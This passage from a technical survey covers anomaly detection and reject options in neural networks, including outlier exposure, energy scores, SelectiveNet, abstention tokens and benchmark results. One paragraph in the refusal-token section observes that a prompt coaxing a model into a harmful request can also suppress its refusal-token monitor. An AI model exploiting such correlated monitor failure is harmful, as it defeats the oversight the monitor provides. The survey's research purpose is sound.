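None of the methods so far tells the network what to do with an unfamiliar input. Outlier exposure does. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to give correct answers on familiar images and to spread their probabilities evenly on stand-in anomalies. With x for a familiar image, x′ for a stand-in and p_k for the probability of class k, the loss is:

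L = L_task(x) − λ·(1/K) × the sum over k of log p_k(x′)

The second term is smallest when every class has the same probability. If the network outputs the logits (4, 1, 0) for a stand-in, which gives one class a probability of 94%, the term is 2.40 before multiplying by λ. If all three probabilities are one third, it is 1.10. For image classifiers, the team set λ to 0.5.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the stand-ins came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. The researchers removed pictures that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets and tested the monitor on separate sets of anomalies. At 95% recall, the false-positive rate fell from 35% to 10% for CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 39% for CIFAR-100. The method also worked for text. Fine-tuning a network that sorts questions by type, with Wikipedia sentences as stand-ins, cut the false-positive rate at 90% recall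 from 44% to 0.8%.

Energy-margin training uses the same kind of stand-ins but a different score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute an input's energy from its logits:

E(x) = −log [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Lower energy suggests a more familiar input. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on the logits' overall size. In one comparison, a familiar and an unfamiliar picture had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

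An engineer can compute this score on a finished network. To widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network with an extra loss:

L_energy = max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

This loss penalizes familiar images with an energy above m_in and stand-ins with an energy below m_out. Suppose the margins are −23 and −5. A familiar image with an energy of −20 adds 9 to the loss, and a stand-in with an energy of −9 adds 16. Once both are on the right side of their margins, the loss is zero and no longer pushes their energies to change.

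The table shows the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, no retraining | 51% | 80% |
| Energy, no retraining | 33% | 74% |
| Outlier exposure | 9% | 58% |
| Energy-margin training | 3% | 48% |

Energy-margin training had little effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate fell from 5.2% to 4.9%, and the CIFAR-100 network's rose from 24.0% to 24.6%. But even with this training, the monitor for the CIFAR-100 network missed almost half of the anomalies.

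A web collection of stand-ins may contain far more pictures of some things than of others, but Liu and colleagues' loss applies the same margin to every picture. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) modifies this loss to apply a larger margin and a heavier weight to stand-ins from the common classes.

### Do the gains carry over to anomalies nobody foresaw?

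Tightening helps only if unfamiliar inputs land in the space around the known classes. appliedAI (2022), a German AI organization, points out that such methods assume that each class forms a single compact region and that the regions are far apart, and that both assumptions typically fail in practice. Kueffner and colleagues' monitor relaxes the first assumption by allowing several clusters per class.

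A more recent comparison tests the idea directly. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, with four different losses. One was cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Prototype loss learns a central point for each class and penalizes an image's squared distance from it, much like Kueffner and colleagues' distance loss. Triplet loss requires each image to be closer to another image of its own class than to one of a different class, by a set margin. (The fourth loss, which ranks images by their scores, does not aim to tighten classes.)

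The table gives AUROC for anomalies similar to the training images, followed by AUROC for clearly different ones.

| Training images | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.882 / 0.910 | 0.879 / 0.913 | 0.889 / 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.800 / 0.799 | 0.770 / 0.805 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.835 / 0.912 | 0.808 / 0.897 | 0.744 / 0.847 |

Triplet loss gave slightly better detection than ordinary training with ten classes. With 200 classes, both tightening losses made detection worse, and triplet loss also cut the network's accuracy from 87% to 68%. Kueffner and colleagues' datasets had between 10 and 43 classes, so their gains may not extend to problems with more classes.

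The comparison is inconclusive, partly because Genç and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best classification accuracy rather than the best detection, so the penalty on distance from the class center had a weight of only 0.01 or 0.001. The monitors for the triplet networks also used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used probabilities. A stronger penalty combined with a distance-based monitor might do better. Still, the results suggest that a loss designed to tighten classes should not be assumed to improve detection without testing.

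There is better evidence that training on stand-in anomalies helps a classifier detect other kinds of anomalies, though this depends on the stand-ins. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained to read house numbers, then exposed to ordinary photographs as stand-ins, became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs, even though the photographs did not resemble them.

The images used as stand-ins for anomalies had to be realistic and varied. When the team used familiar images with added noise, the network learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting other anomalies. Artificial images from a generative network also did little. In one test on CIFAR-10, they raised the false-positive rate at 95% recall from 32% to 37%, and further fine-tuning on real web images brought it down to 12%. Variety mattered more than quantity. Training with 50,000 web images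 worked almost as well as using the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 network whose stand-ins came only from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved.

The network can also learn to tell stand-ins from familiar inputs by superficial cues that real anomalies might not share. In the text experiments, Wikipedia sentences worked much better as stand-ins after the team processed them to look more like the familiar text. Giving more weight to the most difficult stand-ins improved detection of the hardest anomalies but made the network slightly worse at detecting simple ones such as noise.

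Some of the best published results involve anomalies similar to the stand-ins used in training. Liu and colleagues report that energy-margin training raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 network from 0.87 to 0.94, but the CIFAR-100 images come from the same web collection as the stand-ins. Although the team removed those exact images before training, the network still trained on thousands of others from the collection. An operator whose anomalies come from a broken camera or a new kind of vehicle would not have this advantage, and would need to test the retrained network on types of anomaly kept out of the stand-in set.

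## How can a network be built to signal its own uncertainty or decline to answer?

The classifiers in the previous section answer every input, however unusual, and rely on a monitor to flag anomalies. Designers can also train a network to produce a second output that indicates how much to trust its answer. The system then withholds the answer when that output is too low.

### The reject option

Engineers call this a reject option, and Chow analyzed it for character recognition as early as 1957. The system combines a classifier f with a selection score g and a threshold τ:

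output = f(x) if g(x) ≥ τ, and no answer otherwise

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the score tends to be higher for correct answers, also lowers the error. Someone has to handle the rejected inputs. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bank that sets coverage by how many loan applications its staff can check by hand, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*.

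The simplest score for deciding which answers to withhold is the top softmax probability. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) tested this score on a CIFAR-10 network that got 6.79% of images wrong. When the system withheld the 5% of answers with the lowest top probability, the error rate on the rest fell to 4.55%.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that rejects all wrong answers before any right ones. This network gets an average of 6.79 out of 100 CIFAR-10 images wrong. If it rejected five images, all of them errors, 1.79 errors would remain among the other 95, an error rate of 1.9%. Thresholding the top probability therefore achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

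### A separate head for selection

Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that a network should be trained with the option to skip some inputs if it will have that option in use. They compared this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, from which students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who has to study all ten.

Their network, SelectiveNet, has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head f produces the answer, and the selection head g produces a score from 0 to 1. The auxiliary head h learns the same task as f but has to answer every training image, and the engineers discard it after training. With ℓ_i for the prediction loss on image i, g_i for its selection score, φ for the average of these scores and c for the target coverage, the loss is:

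L = α·[(the sum of g_i·ℓ_i) / (the sum of g_i) + λ·max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α)·L_h

The fraction is an average loss in which images with low selection scores count less. The squared term stops the network from lowering this average by rejecting almost everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32 and α to 0.5.

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If every selection score is 1, the average loss is 0.65. Lowering the hard image's score to 0.2 cuts the average to 0.31 and coverage to 0.8. With a coverage target of 0.8 there is no penalty, so training strongly favors rejecting the hard image. With a target of 0.9 the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, which cancels nearly all of the reduction in loss.

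The auxiliary head makes the network learn from the whole training set. Without it, the network would focus on an easy subset before its shared layers had learned good low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong images.

The finished network doesn't hit its target exactly. One trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images. Engineers can correct this by setting the threshold so that a quarter of a set of unlabeled validation images fall below it. Changing the target is harder, because each coverage level requires training a new network. Retraining is also a problem with sensitive data. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) studied training under differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. Every extra training run uses up part of the privacy allowance, so using SelectiveNet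 means either weaker privacy or worse performance.

Another weakness is that during training SelectiveNet only gives doubtful images less weight, as with the score of 0.2 above, and never rejects any. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (Salem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) replaced these weights with random yes-or-no decisions, using a mathematical technique that still lets the network learn from them. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised accuracy at 90% coverage from 88.7% to 89.8%, but made no real difference at 50% and 60% coverage.

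### An extra class for abstaining

A network can also treat "no answer" as one more class. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took the idea from betting on horse races, where a gambler can keep some money back. The network divides its probability between the m real classes and an abstention class. With p_y for the probability of the correct class and p_a for that of abstaining, the loss is:

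L = −log(p_y + p_a / o)

The number o is the payoff for a winning bet, set to 2.2 in this example. A network that puts 90% on the correct class has a loss of about 0.1, while one that puts 90% on a wrong class and 10% on the correct one has a loss of 2.3. Putting everything on abstention gives a loss of 0.79 whichever class is correct. Full abstention therefore has the lowest expected loss when no class has more than a 1 in 2.2 chance of being correct.

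The payoff must be between 1 and m. Below 1, the best strategy is never to bet, and above m, it is always to bet everything. Lower payoffs made the network better at rejecting inputs but made training fragile. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 from the start learned only to abstain, so the first 100 epochs used the ordinary loss instead. Unlike SelectiveNet, a single network trained this way works at every coverage level, because the operator only has to change the threshold on p_a.

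The gambler's loss uses the same payoff for every image. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, made the pressure to abstain depend on how the network has treated each image so far. For every training image they keep a running average t of the network's past predictions, which starts at the true label and moves 1% of the way toward the newest prediction at each update. The loss is:

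L = −[t_y·log p_y + (1 − t_y)·log p_a]

If the network always recognizes an image, t_y stays near 1 and the loss is the ordinary one. If the network keeps giving the labeled class a probability of only 20%, t_y falls to about 0.49 after 100 updates. By then the loss puts about as much weight on abstaining as on matching the label.

The table shows the error on answered CIFAR-10 images, in percent. Huang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the original papers.

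| Method | 100% coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05 | 3.37 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79 | 4.16 | 2.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Top softmax probability | 6.79 | 4.55 | 2.89 | 1.05 | 0.42 |

### Better selection or just a better classifier?

Self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers make fewer errors even when they answer everything (first column), so part of their lead in this comparison doesn't come from choosing when to decline.

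Simple arithmetic separates the two effects. At 95% coverage, self-adaptive training leaves about 3.2 errors per 100 images, and thresholding the ordinary network leaves 4.3. Of that difference of 1.1, about 0.7 was there before either system rejected anything. The five rejected images contained 2.85 errors on average with self-adaptive training and 2.47 with the ordinary network. The abstention class did choose slightly better, but roughly two thirds of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier. (The same sum doesn't work for SelectiveNet, which is a different network at each coverage level.)

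Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They trained networks with the special losses, then ignored the selection head or abstention class and used the top softmax probability to decide what to reject. On ImageNet-100, this worked better than the mechanisms the networks had been trained to use. On CIFAR-10, the differences were within the margin of error. Feng and colleagues concluded that the special losses help because they produce classifiers that generalize better, and that the selection mechanisms themselves contribute little.

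Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* that SelectiveNet's selection head has little to learn from late in training. The head learns to give low scores to images with a high training loss, but by then a modern network can classify almost all its training images correctly. They keep the head rather than rely on softmax probabilities alone, because those are often overconfident. They add a loss term that penalizes the squared difference between the selection score and the top softmax probability, which brings the two closer during training. They report better results than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on ImageNet-100 and two other image datasets.

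*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts a theoretical argument that abstaining based on confidence alone is generally suboptimal, and describes learned alternatives that beat it in experiments. Rabanser and Papernot's analysis helps explain when an alternative could do better. Which answers the system withholds depends only on how a score ranks the inputs, and rescaling the scores to correct overconfidence rarely changes that ranking. A better score needs new information, for instance from the network's features or from several models.

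### What a large comparison found

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 selection methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, measuring each method's error relative to always guessing the most common class. An ensemble ranked first at every coverage level. This method trains several copies of a network from different starting points and thresholds their average top probability. Thresholding a single network's top probability gave the second-lowest average error on both two-class and multiclass problems.

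Deep Gamblers did badly on two-class problems. At 70% coverage its relative error was 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the single network's top probability. This may be partly because the payoff has to lie between 1 and 2 when there are only two classes. For most methods, though, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. At every coverage level at least nine methods were indistinguishable from the ensemble, which needed about ten times as much training as a single network.

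On seven datasets where one class was much less common, Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods also rejected the rarer class more often. At 70% coverage, that class's share of the cases SelectiveNet answered was less than 40% of its share of all cases. A fraud detector built this way could send most of the fraud to human reviewers, which may be welcome, but its accuracy on the cases it answered would then be a poor measure of its ability to recognize fraud.

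The choice of ordinary network may matter more than the method for deciding which inputs it answers. *What Can we Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy when it answered 47% of images, while a competing network could not reach 99% no matter how few it answered. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs, a technique called distillation, consistently gave better uncertainty estimates. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes simple confidence scores as hard to beat once a classifier is well trained.

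The most serious failure for monitoring was on unfamiliar inputs. Pugnana and colleagues gave the image networks pictures made of random pixels, which a good system should always reject. No method rejected all of them on every dataset. The best one, which measures the uncertainty of an ensemble's combined output, still answered 22% on average. On a dataset of tissue images, most methods answered nearly all the random pictures.

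### Networks that preserve distances

A selection score trained only on familiar images won't necessarily be low for random pixels. *CHASE* (2026) describes a related weakness in that a single confidence score cannot show whether a case is hard, unlike the training data, or missing the evidence needed to decide. Distance-preserving networks are designed to provide a separate signal for unfamiliarity.

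They are a response to feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same features. A designer can rule this out by requiring distances between features to stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. For any two inputs x and x′, the features f(x) and f(x′) should satisfy:

a·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b·‖x − x′‖

Here a and b are positive constants. The left-hand side prevents collapse, and the right-hand side stops tiny changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

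Spectral normalization is the usual tool. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. During training, the engineer repeatedly estimates this norm and scales the weights down whenever it exceeds a limit s. This alone guarantees only the right-hand side of the inequality, because a layer whose weights were all zero would respect the limit and still map every input to the same output.

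Protection against collapse comes from combining the limit with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Such a layer computes h(x) = x + r(x). If r stretches distances by at most a factor s below 1, it cannot cancel the difference already present in x, so:

(1 − s)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + s)·‖x − x′‖

With s = 0.5, two inputs that are 10 apart remain between 5 and 15 apart after one layer. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such layers the guaranteed minimum distance is only about 0.01.

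Three well-known designs use the resulting features in different ways:

- DUQ, introduced by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), replaces softmax with a learned center for each class. Its score falls toward zero as an input moves away from every center. It controls distances with a penalty on how fast the output changes with the input, instead of spectral normalization.
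- SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines spectral normalization with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.
- DDU, introduced by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training with spectral normalization, the engineer fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, and the monitor flags inputs that are improbable under all of them.

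DDU's monitor closely resembles the Mahalanobis monitor that engineers attach to finished networks. What is built in is the set of features it reads.

All three need only one network and one pass per input, so they take much less computation to run than an ensemble. However, they require retraining, extra computation at each training step and an architecture that suits the constraint. A strict limit can also reduce accuracy, so engineers often allow s to exceed 1 in image networks, but the inequality then no longer guarantees anything. Distance between pixels is also not the same as difference in meaning. For example, shifting a photograph slightly to the left can change its pixels more than replacing a small but important object does.

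Postels, Segù and colleagues found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) that methods of this family detect unfamiliar inputs well on realistic vision tasks, but that their uncertainty estimates matched actual error rates poorly when conditions shifted. An operator could use such a score to raise an alarm, but should be wary of reading it as a probability of error.

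### Counting evidence

Evidential networks try to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which the top softmax probability cannot do. In the version that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, zero or more, for each of K classes. The probabilities and the uncertainty u are:

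p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = e_1 + … + e_K + K

With three classes and no evidence, each probability is one third and u is 1. With 9 units of evidence for every class, each probability is still one third, but u is 0.1. A monitor could treat the first case as an unfamiliar input and the second as a familiar but ambiguous one. With 27 units for one class and none for the others, u is again 0.1, but that class has a probability of 93%.

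The difficulty is that training labels don't record how much evidence an image contains. The loss rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the wrong ones, so the amounts the network learns to assign depend on how the designer balances the reward and the penalty.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues examined a broad class of these methods. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data should shrink toward zero as the data grow, but they showed that an evidential network's estimate of it does not, even with unlimited data. They argue that the methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, similar to the energy scores of the previous section, and that they can detect such inputs well despite poor uncertainty estimates.

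Despite this criticism, a monitor can still work if it only uses u to rank inputs and its threshold is tested on real data. But an engineer who takes a high u to mean that more training data would help could be badly misled. Shen and colleagues found that accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, for example by using several networks, gave more faithful estimates, but this loses the computational savings that made evidential networks attractive.

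### Tokens for doubt and refusal

A language model selects each token from a fixed vocabulary, so designers can add an abstention token to it, much as they can add an abstention class to a classifier. Ordinary token probabilities are a poor substitute because they reflect both uncertainty about facts and the number of ways to word an answer. A model that reliably answers a question correctly may still spread its probability over several ways of starting the sentence.

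Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, in *I Don't Know: Explicit Modeling of Uncertainty with an [IDK] Token* (2024), added a token that stands for "I don't know" and continued training existing models on ordinary text. When the model's favorite next token is the correct one, the training target stays the same. When it is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token:

λ = ½·(1 − p_correct / p_top)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.4, then λ is 0.25, so the model should now put 75% on the correct token and 25% on "I don't know". The share for "I don't know" grows, up to one half, as the wrong token's probability rises relative to the correct token's. The method needs no list of questions that the model cannot answer, because the model's own mistakes on the text serve as examples.

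On tests of factual knowledge, the retrained models expressed uncertainty where they had previously made mistakes, and lost only a little of their knowledge. As with any reject option, reducing wrong answers also meant withholding some right ones.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues applied a similar idea to refusals in *Refusal Tokens* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on replies that each began with a special token marking the reply as a refusal or an answer, so the model learned to produce this token first. A system can read the refusal token's probability and refuse whenever it exceeds a threshold such as 30%. The team also trained separate tokens for different reasons to refuse, such as unsafe requests and questions about events after the training data end, so an operator can be strict about one and lenient about another. Without the token, changing how often a model refuses usually means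 retraining it on a different mix of examples.

The probability of the refusal token is useful to a monitor because it is a single number available before the reply begins. But a signal this early can miss mistakes that become apparent only once the model has worked through the problem. The signal also comes from the same weights as the reply, so a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request may also lower the probability of the refusal token. The monitor would then fail together with the model.

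## Does building detection in beat adding it afterwards?

Retraining a classifier to make anomalies stand out takes more work than adding a detector to a finished one, so it is only worthwhile if it catches more anomalies or raises fewer false alarms. The papers that introduce these methods are poor evidence of whether it does, because each team chooses its own datasets and settings. Benchmarks that test many methods under the same conditions give better evidence, though they mainly cover image classifiers.

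### What the benchmarks found

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 methods and concluded that those requiring training did not generally outperform detectors added afterwards, but its results were more mixed. Eight of the methods trained a network without stand-in anomalies. On CIFAR-100, the best of the eight reached an AUROC of 0.784 for anomalies similar to the training images, and six of the 13 added detectors did better. On CIFAR-10, the best training method beat every added detector, scoring 0.925 against 0.905 for similar anomalies and 0.967 against 0.928 for clearly different ones. Two other training methods scored only 0.608 and 0.366 on CIFAR-10 for similar anomalies.

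The team ran each method only once and lacked the computing power to run the training methods on ImageNet. Outlier exposure, which trains on stand-ins for anomalies, scored only 0.764 on CIFAR-10, but some of the stand-ins were pictures of familiar classes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) fixed several of these problems. It kept the classes of the stand-ins separate from those of the test anomalies, averaged results over three training runs on all but the largest dataset, and added training on ImageNet. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the best AUROC of each kind for similar anomalies.

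| Training images | Added to a finished network | Trained on familiar images only | Trained with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.782 | 0.765 | Not tested |

For anomalies that differ clearly from the training data, logit normalization, a training method, scored highest on CIFAR-10, with 0.967 compared to 0.935 for the best added detector. On ImageNet-1K, ASH, an added detector that modifies activations, scored 0.957, while the best training method scored 0.922.

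Zhang and colleagues concluded that training methods excel on small datasets and that added detectors are more effective on large ones. The CIFAR-100 results only partly fit the claim about small datasets. On similar anomalies, training without stand-ins gave no advantage. The 0.883 score came from outlier exposure, whose stand-ins resembled one of the test sets. On clearly different anomalies, outlier exposure scored 0.814, slightly below the best added detector at 0.829, although another training method reached 0.857.

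The team also tested a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where the two approaches scored nearly the same. On similar anomalies, the best training method scored 0.848 and the best added detector 0.837. On clearly different anomalies, the best scores were 0.945 and 0.939.

### Training also shapes the added detectors

These comparisons keep the finished network fixed, usually using one with ordinary training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead compared 56 networks that shared an architecture, ResNet-50, and a training dataset, ImageNet, but differed in how their developers had trained them. None of the developers had aimed to improve anomaly detection. The study tested 21 detectors added after training on every network, using eight sets of anomalies that ranged from unfamiliar animals to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

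The table shows that a classifier's accuracy is not a reliable guide to how well it reveals anomalies, although many researchers had assumed that more accurate classifiers were also better at this. The AUROC is the average over all 21 detectors and eight sets.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| On images altered to fool it, strongest version | 54.6% | 0.71 |
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.89 |
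| AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image | 77.6% | 0.90 |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 78.6% | 0.80 |
| Recipe A1 | 80.1% | 0.85 |
| Recipe A1h | 80.2% | 0.76 |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 0.74 |

Detection first improves with accuracy and then gets worse. Up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1. Above that level it was −0.08, and over all the networks it was 0.04. Because −0.08 is so close to zero, higher accuracy itself probably doesn't harm detection. AugMix slightly improved both accuracy and detection, while some other training recipes caused large drops in detection. The initial improvement should also be interpreted with some caution, because most of the low-accuracy networks had trained on adversarial images, which might affect detection in other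 ways.

Krumpl and colleagues examined four networks to find out what the harmful recipes do: the original, one trained with MixUp (which blends pairs of images and their labels), one trained with CutMix, and the TorchVision 2 network, whose recipe combines both with further techniques. From the first network to the last, the features became more compressed, and those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

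The training recipe can greatly affect how well ReAct, a detector that caps unusually high activations, works. On photographs of wild species, its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 17% with the original network, 40% with MixUp, 59% with CutMix and 89% with TorchVision 2. Switching from the original network to TorchVision 2, the newest recipe, would raise accuracy by almost five points, but ReAct would no longer work as a monitor. The researchers retuned the detectors for the different networks, so outdated settings are unlikely to explain the higher error rates.

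Other detectors held up better. GRAM, which checks correlations between activations in several layers, lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average compared with its result on the original network. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied much more. Like ASH and ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the original network. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers developed these detectors on networks of that kind and fitted them to those networks' quirks.

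The team also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of anomaly accounted for 34%, and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, more than the network alone (10%) or the detector alone (7%). When they left out the hardest anomalies, which most detectors detect poorly, the share for the pairing rose to about a third. Comparing added detectors is therefore of little use without specifying how the network was trained.

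GRAM was stable, but it was no better than chance at separating the networks' wrong answers on familiar images from their right ones (AUROC 0.50). The top softmax probability scored 0.85 on this task, but it often failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the networks had misclassified. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure may need two scores.

How well a bolt-on monitor works therefore depends on training decisions, even those made without monitoring in mind. Recipes A1 and A1h gave almost the same accuracy, but the average detector scored 0.85 on A1 and only 0.76 on A1h. A developer choosing between such networks could test a detector on both and pick the one where it works better, with little extra effort or loss of accuracy. These results don't show that the more elaborate training methods help, though, because none of the 56 networks used them.

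### Training for separation, then adding a score

A developer can combine the two approaches. Training can make a model respond more differently to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a detector added afterwards can measure that difference.

Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019) ran an early test in *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They fine-tuned networks with a variant of outlier exposure, then added either a Mahalanobis monitor or one based on correlations between activations. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the combination usually caught more anomalies than the added monitor alone. For a network trained on house numbers, the correlation monitor caught 85.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures before fine-tuning and 98.3% after. Many of the other gains were only one or two percentage points, because the monitors already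 caught almost every anomaly. Both comparisons used the added monitor alone as the baseline, so they do not measure how much adding a monitor improves on fine-tuning alone.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet-1K with AugMix, a training method designed to make classifiers more robust. On anomalies similar to the training images, AugMix raised the AUROC of ASH, the better detector, from 0.782 to 0.822, but raised that of the top-probability monitor only from 0.760 to 0.775.

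The most informative experiment is by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, because it includes a control. Their added detector is SCALE. It multiplies all of an image's late-layer activations by exp(r), where:

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest 15% of activations)

It then computes the energy score from the result. Suppose the largest 15% make up 40% of the total for a familiar image and 50% for an unfamiliar one. The factor is exp(2.5), or about 12.2, for the familiar image and exp(2), or about 7.4, for the unfamiliar one. Familiar images tend to have the larger factor, so the scaling widens the gap between the two scores.

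The team also developed ISH, a training method that fine-tunes a network while giving more weight to images with a large factor. They compared it with ordinary training for the same number of extra epochs. All the networks in the table use SCALE as the detector.

| Training on ImageNet-1K | Epochs | Similar anomalies | Clearly different anomalies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.814 | 0.965 | 76.1% |
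| Ordinary, continued | 100 | 0.827 | 0.962 | 76.8% |
| ISH | 100 | 0.840 | 0.968 | 76.7% |
| RegMixup, another image-blending method | 120 | 0.809 | 0.959 | 76.9% |
| AugMix | 180 | 0.836 | 0.960 | 77.6% |

ISH gave the best detection in both columns. For similar anomalies it scored 0.026 higher than SCALE alone, but the control, ten more epochs of ordinary training, produced half of that gain. Some of the other half may come from a smaller weight decay, which Xu and colleagues found to help.

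Even the best combination detects similar anomalies poorly. At 95% recall, its false-positive rate was 56%, compared with 60% for SCALE on the original network.

Some combinations of training method and detector also make detection worse. RegMixup made SCALE slightly worse, and PixMix, which mixes training images with complex patterns, cut the AUROC of ASH on clearly different anomalies from 0.957 to 0.922, so a team has to test the pair it plans to use.

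Combining the two approaches also helped in a harder test, in which Zhang and colleagues added blurred, stylized and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes. Most detectors wrongly treated many of these as anomalies, and their AUROC for anomalies that resemble the familiar classes fell by more than 0.10. The top-probability monitor dropped from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a training method that sorts classes into groups, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The highest score, 0.697, came from a network trained with AugMix and then given a detector called SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored template for each class.

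### What each approach costs

| Cost | Adding a detector | Training for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Usually none | Usually under 1 point, sometimes far more |
| Training compute | None | From a few extra epochs to many times an ordinary run |
| Running time | From almost none to a large increase | The same range, depending on the score |
| Access | Outputs or activations, often with training images | Weights and training images |
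| Each model update | Refit the detector and test it again | Repeat the training, recheck accuracy, then refit and test |

Some added detectors alter the model's activations, which can affect accuracy if the system also takes its answers from the altered activations. On ImageNet-1K, ReAct and one version of ASH each lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points this way. An engineer can avoid this by computing the answer from the original activations and using the altered ones only for the anomaly score, which means running just the last layer twice.

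Most training methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but CSI cut it from 77% to 62% on CIFAR-100, and another method cut it from 86% to 68% on ImageNet-200.

Yang and colleagues compared training compute by recording times on CIFAR-100. The added detectors took one to 19 minutes, and the training methods without stand-ins took 40 minutes to almost ten hours. The comparison favors the added detectors because it leaves out the time needed to train the network they monitor. A team that has to train a classifier anyway would need little extra time for the fastest training methods.

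Running time depends mainly on the score. The top probability and the largest logit take almost no time to compute, while a nearest-neighbor search can take orders of magnitude longer. Some training methods also need slow scores. Zhang and colleagues list rotation prediction, the best training method on ImageNet-1K for anomalies that resemble normal data, among those that greatly increase running time. Nearest-neighbor detectors also store features that might expose private training data.

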